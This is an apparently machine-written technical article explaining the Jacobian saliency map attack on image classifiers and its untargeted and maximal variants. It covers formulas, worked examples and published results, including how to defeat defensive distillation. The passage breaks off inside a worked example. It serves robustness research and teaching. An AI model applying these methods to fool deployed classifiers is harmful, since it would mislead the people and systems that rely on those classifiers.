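# Maximal, weighted and probabilistic variants of the Jacobian saliency map attack

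## How the original attack chooses pixels in pairs

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) causes a classifier to mislabel an image by changing a small share of its pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* and tested it on images of handwritten digits. Changing about one pixel in 25 was usually enough to make the classifier label a digit as whichever other digit the attacker had chosen. Such images are adversarial examples, inputs changed on purpose so that a model gets them wrong while a person still sees the original content. Researchers use them to test how easily a classifier fails, and sometimes add them to its training data to make it harder to fool. Later versions of JSMA keep most of the procedure but change the formula that ranks the pixels.

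### Classifiers, derivatives and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, called features, which here range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A grey pixel has one feature, while a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. The 2015 tests use digits from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has 784 features.

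From these numbers the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit $Z_k$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$F_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so that class also has the largest logit.

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every feature. Its entry $\partial Z_k / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score of class $k$ changes as feature $i$ increases. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. JSMA computes these derivatives with the network's weights held fixed, unlike training, which differentiates the error with respect to the weights.

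Papernot and colleagues use a toy network to show why this table helps an attacker. The network has two inputs and has learned the logical AND. Its output is 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37), close to the correct answer of 0, but 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply in that region and is small when either input is near 0. An attacker who can see the spike knows where a small change to the input will change the output a lot.

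JSMA is a white-box attack because computing the Jacobian requires full knowledge of the network's architecture and weights, though not its training data. Keeping the architecture and weights secret does not necessarily protect a network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) cites earlier work in which attackers who could only query a model trained a substitute, attacked the substitute, and used the altered images against the original.

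JSMA is also a targeted attack. It succeeds only if the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class $t$, the target, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any class other than the true class $y$.

JSMA measures how much an image has changed by the L0 distance, the number of features that differ between the original and the altered image. The size of each change does not matter, so pushing a grey pixel all the way to white counts the same as a faint adjustment. The result tends to be a few conspicuous speckles. Other common measures are the L2 distance (straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly) and the L∞ distance (the largest change to any one feature). In colour images, JSMA counts each colour channel separately, so a pixel that changes in all three channels adds 3 to the L0 distance. Carlini and Wagner prefer to count it as 1, because they see little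 sense in an attacker who can alter one colour of a pixel and not the others. The two counts agree on greyscale digits, which have only one channel.

### The saliency map

A saliency map gives every feature a score for how useful it would be to change it. The idea comes from visualisation, where such maps show which parts of an image drove a prediction. JSMA's version needs two numbers for each feature $i$:

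$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the effect on the target class and $\beta_i$ is the summed effect on all the other classes. (The 2015 paper writes the map with the probabilities $F_k$ but computes it from the logits.) If the attacker intends to raise features, the score is

$$S^+_i = -\alpha_i \beta_i \ \text{ when } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0, \qquad S^+_i = 0 \ \text{ in every other case.}$$

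The two sign conditions exclude any feature whose increase would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the other classes. The product ranks the remaining features.

Lowering a feature has the opposite effect on every output, so the map for lowering reverses both conditions:

$$S^-_i = -\alpha_i \beta_i \ \text{ when } \alpha_i < 0 \text{ and } \beta_i > 0, \qquad S^-_i = 0 \ \text{ in every other case.}$$

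In the raising map, a feature with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -2$ scores 4, while one with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = -0.1$ scores only 0.5, although it raises the target far more. The score is a product, so a strong effect on one side counts for little when the other side is close to zero, even though Papernot and colleagues describe a high score as the mark of a feature that strongly raises the target, strongly lowers the rest, or both. Because $\beta$ is a sum, a feature can also pass the second condition while raising one of the rival classes, as long as the others fall by more in total.

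To check that the map finds features with some connection to the target, they ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each digit. The pixels the attack turned on formed a clearly recognisable target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5, but the other six were less legible.

### Why the attack scores two pixels at once

The sign conditions are hard cut-offs, so a feature with a large $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1 scores zero, the same as a useless feature. Few single pixels pass both conditions. Wiyatno and Xu (2018) explain in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* that the second condition is usually the obstacle, because the summed derivative over all the non-target classes often has the wrong sign.

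The remedy of Papernot and colleagues is to score pairs. For features $p$ and $q$, the attack adds the two alphas and the two betas, applies the same sign conditions to the sums, and multiplies:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \alpha_p + \alpha_q, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \beta_p + \beta_q, \qquad \text{score} = -\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}$$

Their own example has two pixels that both fail alone.

| | α | β | Meets both conditions? | Score |
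| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | No, β is above 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | No, α is below 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes | 26.55 |

Pixel 1 raises the target class a lot and the other classes very slightly. Pixel 2 lowers the other classes a lot and the target slightly. Each pixel's unwanted effect is small compared with the other's useful effect. When the score is multiplied out, pixel 1's alpha times pixel 2's beta contributes 30 points, and the other three products subtract 3.45. A pair's score is therefore not the sum of two single scores, and the best pair need not contain the best single pixel.

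The argument for pairs also applies to larger groups. Three pixels could compensate for one another's flaws in more ways than two, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples, and even searching the pairs takes a lot of computation on larger images. The attack could also select single features. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) wrote one-feature and two-feature forms of their own later variant and got better results from pairs, though each step takes more computation.

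### The loop

The attack starts from the original image. Its search domain, the set of features it may still change, initially contains every feature. The attack then repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the Jacobian at the image as it now stands.
2. Score every pair in the search domain, and take the pair with the largest score among those with $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$ (both signs reversed when lowering).
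3. Add a fixed amount $\theta$ to both features of that pair.
4. Drop either feature from the domain if it now stands at 0 or 1.
5. Run the classifier on the new image. Stop if its answer is $t$, if the iterations have run out, or if too few features remain; otherwise return to the first step.

Papernot and colleagues chose a step of $\theta = +1$. Since features run from 0 to 1, this immediately raises both pixels to the maximum, whatever their starting values. They had found that smaller or negative steps increased the number of features changed, which they wanted to keep low. But Wiyatno and Xu report anecdotally that, on digits, smaller steps gave altered images that had a smaller L2 distance from the originals and looked more like them.

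With $\theta = 1$, the attack changes two features per iteration and each feature at most once. The L0 distance is therefore twice the number of iterations, so an attack that changes fewer features also takes fewer iterations.

The published pseudocode starts from all the features, including pixels that are already white, although raising those has no effect. The code in CleverHans, a widely used open-source library of attacks, removes them before the first iteration. It also removes each pair from the domain after changing it, whether or not its pixels are saturated. This makes no difference with full steps, but with a smaller $\theta$ it limits each feature to one partial change.

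The limit on iterations comes from the distortion cap $\Upsilon$, the largest percentage of features that the attack may change before it counts as having failed. For an image with $n$ features,

$$\text{maximum iterations} = \left\lfloor \frac{n \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

The formula divides by 2 because each iteration changes two features, and the brackets mean rounding down. The cap in the main MNIST test was 14.5%, and $784 \times 14.5 / 200 = 56.84$, so the attack had 56 iterations and could change at most 112 pixels. The same percentage would allow far more iterations on a larger image, so Combey and colleagues lowered the cap to 3.7% on CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 features each. This again gives 56 iterations.

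The formula for the iteration limit works when each step changes a feature by its full range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version for smaller steps, which also divides by $1/\theta$ rounded up. At $\theta = 0.1$, this would leave fewer than six iterations on MNIST. But a feature that changes by 0.1 at a time needs more iterations to saturate, so the extra factor seems to belong in the numerator.

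### The 2015 test on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, then a layer of 500 neurons and a ten-class softmax. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

The first test used ten images, one per digit, with no cap on how many pixels the attack could change. The attack made the classifier label each image as each of the nine other digits. It succeeded in all 90 cases, both when it increased pixel values and when it decreased them.

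The large test used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. The attack tried all nine wrong digits as targets for every image, making 270,000 attempts, with $\theta = +1$ and a cap of 14.5% on the share of features changed. It succeeded in 97.10% of them. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the features on average, which is about 32 of the 784 pixels and takes about 16 of the 56 permitted iterations. Including the failures raises the average change to 4.44%. The success rate was between 97.05% and 97.19% on all three sets, so it made little difference whether the network had trained on an image.

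The researchers chose the cap after varying it and finding that a higher one hardly improved the success rate. They also recruited 349 participants online to test how much alteration people tolerate. Participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. When pixel values were raised, they named about 90% correctly at distortions below 14.29% (112 of 784 pixels) and 71% above that level. The experiment supports the claim that people can still read the digit at low distortion. The paper goes further and concludes that people cannot perceive the changes, although speckles on a black background are easy to see.

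Lowering pixels worked much less well. Over 9,000 attempts, the success rate was 64.7%, with an average change of 3.62% among the successes. That average is slightly better than the one for raising pixels, but it leaves out the roughly one third of attempts that failed, which included most of the harder images. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels removes information the network needs to recognise anything. It may also matter that most of an MNIST image is already black, since a black pixel cannot go lower.

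Some target digits were much harder to produce than others, with 1 and 7 the hardest and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest. As starting points, 1, 7 and 9 were easy and 0, 2 and 8 were hard. The researchers tracked the probabilities during individual attacks and found that difficult pairs of digits needed more changes to leave the original class. After that, the remaining distance to the target was about the same for all pairs.

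The saliency map from the first iteration gives some indication of how hard the attack will be. Papernot and colleagues define an "adversarial distance" as 1 minus the share of nonzero entries in that map. A value near 1 means that hardly any entries pass the sign conditions, so the attack should be hard. To support the measure, they compare two charts over the pairs of digits, which show a similar pattern.

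The 97% success rate does not seem to carry over well to other networks, even within the LeNet family. Combey and colleagues ran JSMA with the same cap against two LeNet-5 models they had trained. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on the model with 98.94% test accuracy, but in only 87.34% on the model with 99.49%. They attribute the drop to the second model being better. Test accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 2015 network scored nearly as high, at 99.41%. The more resistant model also stands out for its 99.98% training accuracy, but two networks are too few to establish whether that explains its resistance.

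### Why the search is greedy and not optimal

At each iteration, the attack changes the pair of pixels that looks best at that point, and it never restores a changed pixel to its original value. Papernot and colleagues call this a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". A pixel that was useful in the third iteration may be superfluous by the tenth, but it stays white and still counts towards the L0 distance.

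The score is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to raise the target's logit above every other. Suppose there are just two classes, the target trails the true class by 7.5, and the derivatives stay constant as pixels change. One pair has $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = -3$, for a score of 9, and closes the gap by 6. Another has $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = -1$, for a score of 7, and closes it by 8. JSMA picks the first pair and then needs a second iteration, so it changes four pixels when the second pair alone would have been enough.

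In real networks, the derivatives do not stay constant. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but JSMA uses it to choose changes that cover a pixel's whole remaining range. In the AND network, the derivatives at (1, 0) are almost zero and give no hint of the jump near 0.4. Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) suggest that the problem is serious in practice. On nine CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and the true effect of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on a standard model it was slightly negative. These figures do not measure JSMA's own map, because they concern the gap between the true class and its strongest rival at points that a different attack had reached. But they involve the same use of a local slope to predict the effect of a full pixel change.

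Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its altered version, with a correlation above 0.9. These lines came from their own attack, so they are favourable cases, but the result helps explain why JSMA, which relies on slopes, succeeds as often as it does. JSMA also limits the damage from a bad prediction by recomputing the Jacobian after every pair, but it keeps each change without checking whether it helped.

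Finding the true minimum number of pixels would be much harder. There are roughly $10^{57}$ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784, and no shortcut is likely to work for every network. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that, for networks with hidden layers and features that are either 0 or 1, deciding whether changing at most $k$ features can flip the classifier's answer is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can answer the question efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. The question is easy for networks without hidden layers, because flipping a feature shifts a single weighted sum by a fixed amount, so the greedy method of flipping the most helpful features first is optimal. The hardness result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how far JSMA's 32 pixels are from the minimum on an ordinary digit.

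## Derivatives of logits or of probabilities

The name JSMA covers two attacks that use the same loop and formula. One builds its saliency map from derivatives of the logits $Z_k$, the other from derivatives of the softmax probabilities $F_k$. With probabilities, the map's two sign conditions become a single condition, and the slow search over pairs of pixels is unnecessary.

### Where the two versions come from

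Papernot and colleagues define the map and write the pseudocode in terms of probabilities, but they compute the map from logits. Their code takes the derivatives at the last hidden layer, whose ten neurons, one per digit, feed the softmax. In the section on their crafting algorithm, they explain that the softmax produces extreme derivatives because it forces the outputs to sum to 1, and that these derivatives make the map less accurate. They report better results with the hidden layer but give no figures for the comparison.

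The probability version comes from a second paper by the same group, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which proposes a defence for classifiers. A first network learns the task with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant, the temperature $T$. Its output probabilities become the training labels for a second network with the same layers and temperature. After training, $T$ is set back to 1. The researchers tested this defence by attacking the second network using the Jacobian of its "output", which could mean either the logits or the probabilities. When asked by Carlini and Wagner, they confirmed that they had used the probabilities for the distilled networks.

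Their measurements also suggest that they used derivatives of probabilities. After distillation at $T = 100$, the average derivative was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Derivatives of logits would probably not shrink this much, since this kind of training makes the logits larger.

Papernot's group introduced both the logit and probability versions, and Carlini and Wagner gave them separate names and compared them. Later papers disagree about who introduced which. Wiyatno and Xu, and the 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues, treat the probability version as the original and attribute the logit version to Carlini and Wagner. Combey and colleagues correctly state that the first version used logits.

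The labels are also inconsistent. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F, with an ordinary hyphen. Wiyatno and Xu put a plus or minus sign in that position, so their JSMA+F increases pixel values and their JSMA-F decreases them, both using probabilities. Combey and colleagues use an ordinary hyphen, even for attacks they take from Wiyatno and Xu. As a result, the untargeted attack NT-JSMA-F increases pixel values in Combey and colleagues' paper but decreases them in Wiyatno and Xu's.

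Confusing these labels can distort a comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, Wiyatno and Xu's JSMA-F changed 32.3 features on average and their JSMA+F changed 17.5. A reader who matched an attack that raises pixel values to its counterpart by label alone would pick the JSMA-F figure, which is nearly twice the correct one.

### Why probabilities make the pair search unnecessary

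The probabilities of all the classes sum to 1 for every possible image. If a change to feature $i$ raises some of them, the others must fall by the same total. In terms of derivatives,

$$\sum_k F_k = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The first term is $\alpha_i$ and the second is $\beta_i$, so in the probability version

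$$\beta_i = -\alpha_i$$

The map for raising pixels requires $\alpha_i > 0$ and $\beta_i < 0$. These are now the same requirement. For a pair of features $p$ and $q$, the two sums are also opposites, and the score becomes

$$-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq} = (\alpha_p + \alpha_q)^2 \quad \text{when } \alpha_p + \alpha_q > 0$$

Squaring positive sums preserves their order, so the best pair is the one with the largest sum $\alpha_p + \alpha_q$. This pair always consists of the two features with the largest individual derivatives. For example, if four features have derivatives of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, the first two have a sum of 0.07 and a score of 0.0049, the highest of any pair. To lower pixels, the attack instead picks the two features with the most negative derivatives.

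An attacker can thus sort the features by their derivatives and take the top two. On an MNIST digit, this means ranking 784 numbers instead of scoring 306,936 pairs. The attack then amounts to following the gradient of the target's probability, two pixels at a time. The attacker needs only that row of the Jacobian, because the other nine rows enter the score only through $\beta$.

None of this holds for logits, because they have no fixed sum. Papernot and colleagues give this as their reason for checking both signs, because the other logits need not fall when the target's logit rises.

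Their example of two pixels that fail alone but succeed together also depends on logits. With probabilities, $\beta$ would equal $-\alpha$, so pixel 1, with an $\alpha$ of 5, would have a $\beta$ of −5 instead of 0.1, and pixel 2, with an $\alpha$ of −0.5, would have a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of −6. Pixel 1 would then pass on its own, and adding pixel 2 would only reduce the score. With logits, a pixel's value depends on its partner, so no ranking of single pixels is guaranteed to find the best pair.

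Later papers' argument for pairs has the same limit. Wiyatno and Xu blame the second sign condition for the failure of single pixels, but they write the map with probabilities, where a feature fails that condition only when it also fails the first. In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues write the pair search with probability derivatives and then criticise it for testing every pair at every iteration, which the probability version can avoid.

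Choosing pixels in pairs still makes a small difference. Changing two pixels before recomputing the derivatives halves the number of recomputations, but the second pixel is then chosen using slightly outdated derivatives. If only one feature has a positive derivative, the pair rule may also raise a second feature that lowers the target's probability, as long as the sum of the two derivatives is positive.

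An experiment by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, supports the derivation. They attacked distilled networks with probability derivatives, after dividing the logits by $T$, and found that searching one pixel at a time worked as well as searching pairs. They put the saving at a factor of 768. (An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the factor is about half as large if each pair counts once.) Their rule was to change the pixel $p$ with the largest value of

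$$2\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j=0}^{9} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_p}$$

The sum runs over all ten classes, so it is always zero. This leaves twice the target's derivative, so the rule selects the pixel where that derivative is largest.

The rule comes from replacing the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$, which Carlini and Wagner say gave slightly better results. But when $\beta = -\alpha$, the product is $\alpha^2$ and the difference is $2\alpha$, and both rank positive values of $\alpha$ in the same order. The improvement may have come from rounding, since squaring a derivative of $10^{-25}$ gives $10^{-50}$, which the usual 32-bit number format rounds to zero.

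The derivation also affects how to interpret a reported failure on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. Carlini and Wagner recorded both versions of JSMA as failing on every image because searching over pairs of 268,203 features took too much computation. They add that success falls sharply without the pair search, but do not specify for which version. This is a real obstacle for the logit version, but the probability version does not need the search, so its recorded failure does not show how well it would work.

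### How the two versions rank pixels

The two versions can also disagree about which pixels are useful. The derivative of the target's probability, in terms of logits, is

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t \left( \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k F_k\, \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

The bracketed term compares the slope of the target's logit with the probability-weighted average of the slopes of all classes' logits. The logit version's $\beta$ counts every non-target class equally, including classes with probabilities near zero.

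Take a classifier with three classes and two candidate pixels:

| Class | Probability | Pixel A: logit derivative | Pixel A: probability derivative | Pixel B: logit derivative | Pixel B: probability derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.09 | 1 | −0.0765 | 1 | 0.1602 |
| True class | 0.90 | 2 | 0.1350 | −1 | −0.1980 |
| Third class | 0.01 | −4 | −0.0585 | 3 | 0.0378 |

In the logit version, pixel A has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -2$. It passes both conditions and scores 2, although raising it helps the true class more than the target. Pixel B has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, so it scores zero, although it raises the target and lowers the true class. The unlikely third class decides both results. The probability version rejects pixel A and accepts pixel B. (In each probability column, the three derivatives sum to zero.)

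Carlini and Wagner describe the same weakness. If increasing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, the logit version will not select that pixel. They find it "perhaps surprising" that this version works on ordinary networks at all. Combey and colleagues later kept the logits but weighted each class by its probability.

The formula also casts doubt on the 2015 reason for preferring logits. Probability derivatives can indeed be extreme, because the factor $F_t$ may be tiny at the start of an attack and large near the end. But within one iteration, $F_t$ multiplies every feature's derivative by the same amount, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order, unless they become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

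### Which version changes fewer features

Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions against networks distilled at $T = 1$. At that temperature distillation offers no particular protection, and the probability version needed about as many changes as it did on undistilled networks. They attacked every test image that the network classified correctly, with full steps and no limit on iterations. For each image, they counted only the target class that took the fewest iterations to reach. The average numbers of features changed were:

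| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raising, probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Raising, logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Lowering, probabilities | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Lowering, logits | 44.5 | 88.5 | 54.3 |

The logit version changed 2.6 to 2.9 times as many features as the probability version in every comparison. Its altered images were also further from the originals in L2 distance, for example 5.19 against 3.23 for the attacks that raise pixels on MNIST. Success rates hardly differed. The logit version that lowers pixels succeeded on 99.1% of MNIST images and 95.4% of Fashion-MNIST images, and every other attack succeeded on every image.

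Carlini and Wagner found a smaller difference on MNIST and the opposite result on CIFAR-10. They attacked the first 1,000 test images in each collection and counted any success, however many changes it took. Their results cover the easiest target class for each image, a random one and the hardest one. The average L0 distances were:

| Target class | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits |
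| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest | 17 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Random | 45 | 56 | 110 | 58 |
| Hardest | 100 | 180 | 240 | 150 |

The logit version also failed on 2% of MNIST images with the hardest target, so its figure of 180 leaves out those failures.

Probabilities do better than logits on MNIST in both studies. With the easiest target, the two results for probabilities are close, at 17.9 and 17 changes, but for logits Wiyatno and Xu report 52.0 changes and Carlini and Wagner only 20. The 52.0 is closer to the 56 that Carlini and Wagner report for a random target. Perhaps Wiyatno and Xu's logit rows do not use the easiest target for each image, though their description says they do. Differences between the networks or the code could also be responsible. An advantage of about 20%, as in Carlini and Wagner's results for easy and random targets, seems a safer estimate for MNIST than a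 factor of three.

Another reason to be cautious about the larger gap is that the published figures disagree. In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues report 34.8 changes on MNIST for the probability version that raises pixels, compared with 16.9 for the undistilled network in the 2018 paper, although both papers describe the same rule for choosing the target. Carlini and Wagner's figure of 17 supports the 2018 result.

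On CIFAR-10, the studies disagree even about which version is better, and neither explains why. Carlini and Wagner's network was heavily overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones. Such networks tend to be overconfident, which could push some scores low enough to round to zero. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the 2015 distillation experiments, an undistilled CIFAR-10 network with the same layers had average derivatives below $10^{-40}$ for only 8 of 10,000 test images.

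Success rates under a cap on changed pixels do not settle the matter either. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, the attack, presumably in its probability version, succeeded in 95.89% of 900 attempts on the undistilled MNIST network, changing at most 112 pixels. The logit version had reached 97.10% in the earlier tests, but on a different network.

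Attackers still use logits because probability derivatives vanish on very confident models. Networks distilled at $T = 100$ are an extreme case. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in such a network, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary one. When logits are this far apart, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the derivatives usually round to zero.

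On networks distilled at this temperature, Wiyatno and Xu found that the probability version that raises pixels succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The logit version succeeded on all of them, with an average of 37.1 changes on MNIST and 46.8 on CIFAR-10. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner, who report that the logit version also fails on distilled networks. They argue that larger logits make its main weakness worse, because small relative changes in very unlikely classes can then rule out a useful pixel. Wiyatno and Xu's attack needed to reach only the easiest of nine target classes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

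Dividing the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax can also make the probability version effective again. With this change and the one-pixel rule, Carlini and Wagner succeeded in 96.4% of targeted attempts on a network distilled at $T = 100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The modified attack was designed for distilled networks, but it also succeeded in 86% of attempts on an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels on average. Wiyatno and Xu did not use this remedy because it requires the attacker to know which defence is in place.

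## Attacking without a target class and in both directions

Before running JSMA, the attacker must choose which wrong class to aim for and whether to raise or lower pixel values. In the 2015 tests, some digits were much harder to reach than others, and raising pixel values succeeded far more often than lowering them. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer doesn't need a fixed target and may not know in advance which class is easiest to reach. For this attacker, Wiyatno and Xu proposed an untargeted variant, NT-JSMA, which drops the target class, and a maximal variant, M-JSMA, which also picks the direction of change at each step.

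### Lowering the true class

NT-JSMA lowers the true class $y$ instead of raising a target. Its formulas look like JSMA's, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now computed for $y$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_y}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Raising a feature lowers the true class's output if $\alpha_i < 0$, and raises the total output of the other classes if $\beta_i > 0$. These are the conditions of $S^-$, the map that JSMA uses for lowering features. NT-JSMA therefore swaps the two maps, using $S^-$ to pick features to raise and $S^+$ to pick features to lower, both computed for the true class $y$. The attack still scores pairs of features and recomputes the Jacobian after each change, but it stops as soon as the classifier outputs any class other than $y$.

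Wiyatno and Xu's main experiments use derivatives of probabilities. As in the targeted attack, $\beta_i = -\alpha_i$, so no pair search is necessary. The version that raises pixels takes the two features with the most negative $\partial F_y / \partial x_i$. The gradient of the classifier's training loss would rank the features in the same order. The usual loss is $-\log F_y$, and

$$\frac{\partial (-\log F_y)}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{1}{F_y}\,\frac{\partial F_y}{\partial x_i}$$

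where $1/F_y$ is the same for every feature. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, uses this gradient too. It shifts every pixel by a small amount, whereas NT-JSMA with full steps pushes two pixels as far as they will go.

The pair of pixels that lowers $F_y$ the most may not be the pair that brings another class closest to winning, because the map does not account for how the other classes share the probability the true class loses. Suppose one pair would raise the strongest rival's probability by 0.12 and leave the other rivals unchanged, while a second pair would raise each of nine rivals by 0.02. NT-JSMA picks the second pair because it lowers the true class by 0.18 rather than 0.12. But the first pair would narrow the gap between the true class and its strongest rival more, by 0.24 compared with 0.20.

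Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. With ten classes, the targeted approach takes nine runs, while NT-JSMA takes one.

The attacker also gives up control over which wrong class the model predicts. In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one of these breeds to the other, which is easy to achieve and fairly harmless.

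### The maximal attack line by line

At every iteration, M-JSMA compares all the moves that JSMA and NT-JSMA could make. With ten classes, it can raise or lower a pair of features to favour any of the nine wrong classes or to weaken the true class, which gives 20 saliency maps. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Put every feature in the search domain. Create a history vector $\eta$ with one entry per feature, all set to 0.
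2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image and set the best score so far, $\gamma$, to 0.
3. For every pair of features in the domain and every class $k$, including $y$, compute $\alpha_{pq}$ and $\beta_{pq}$ for that class.
4. If $-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq} > \gamma$, store the pair, make its score the new $\gamma$, and store the step
$$\theta' = \begin{cases} -\operatorname{sign}(\alpha_{pq})\,\theta & \text{if } k = y \\ \phantom{-}\operatorname{sign}(\alpha_{pq})\,\theta & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$
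5. Add $\theta'$ to both features of the stored pair. Cut back any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, or that lies more than $\epsilon$ from the feature's original value.
6. Drop either feature from the domain if it now stands at 0 or 1, or if its entry in $\eta$ equals $-\theta'$.
7. Write $\theta'$ into $\eta$ for both features.
8. Run the classifier. Stop if its answer is no longer $y$, if the iterations have run out, or if fewer than two features remain. Otherwise return to step 2.

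The 2018 listing also stops the attack when no pair scores above zero, but the 2019 listing omits this check. The omission matters for networks whose derivatives have all rounded to zero.

JSMA can raise a pair only if $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$. M-JSMA drops these two conditions, but step 4 still requires $\alpha_{pq}$ and $\beta_{pq}$ to have opposite signs, and either may be the positive one. This is because $\gamma$ starts at 0, so a pair can be selected only if $-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}$ is positive.

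The sign of $\alpha_{pq}$ then sets the direction. For a wrong class, M-JSMA considers only raising the pair when $\alpha_{pq}$ is positive and only lowering it when $\alpha_{pq}$ is negative, because these changes should strengthen that class. For the true class the rule is reversed, so that the change should weaken it.

When the derivatives are of probabilities, $\alpha_{pq}$ and $\beta_{pq}$ always have opposite signs and the score is $\alpha_{pq}^2$. M-JSMA then looks for the pair with the largest effect, in either direction, on any single class. The loop in step 3, run as written, covers 3,069,360 combinations of pair and class on an MNIST digit. A program can get the same result by checking only 20 candidates, two per class, because the best pair for each class is either the two features with the highest derivatives or the two with the lowest.

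M-JSMA moves both features of a pair in the same direction, although it can raise two pixels in one iteration and lower two in the next. If one pixel has a derivative of 0.3 and another has −0.3, their sum is 0 and so is the pair's score, even though moving the pixels in opposite directions would combine their effects.

The history vector prevents a pixel from moving up and down endlessly, which could otherwise happen with $\theta = 0.1$. M-JSMA lets a pixel reverse once and then removes it from the domain. If the pixel had moved only one step before the reversal, it returns to its original value and no longer counts towards the L0 distance. M-JSMA can thus undo a small mistake, which the original attack cannot do in either of its one-way forms. The history vector has no effect when $\theta = 1$, because a pixel reaches 0 or 1 on its first move and leaves the domain.

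The limit $\epsilon$ in step 5 can trap the published algorithm in a loop. If $\epsilon = 0.5$, a black pixel can rise only to mid-grey. Because 0.5 is neither 0 nor 1, the pixel stays in the domain. Once both features of the best pair have reached such a limit, the step changes neither the image nor the Jacobian, and the next iteration selects the same pair again. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on iterations, so their program presumably handled this case differently. Combey and colleagues report that the original implementations were not available, and they wrote their own.

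### One step on four pixels

In this example, a three-class classifier assigns a four-pixel image probabilities of 0.60 for the true class $y$, 0.30 for rival class A and 0.10 for rival class B. The attack uses full steps.

| Pixel | Value | Derivative of $F_y$ | Derivative of $F_A$ | Derivative of $F_B$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
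| 3 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
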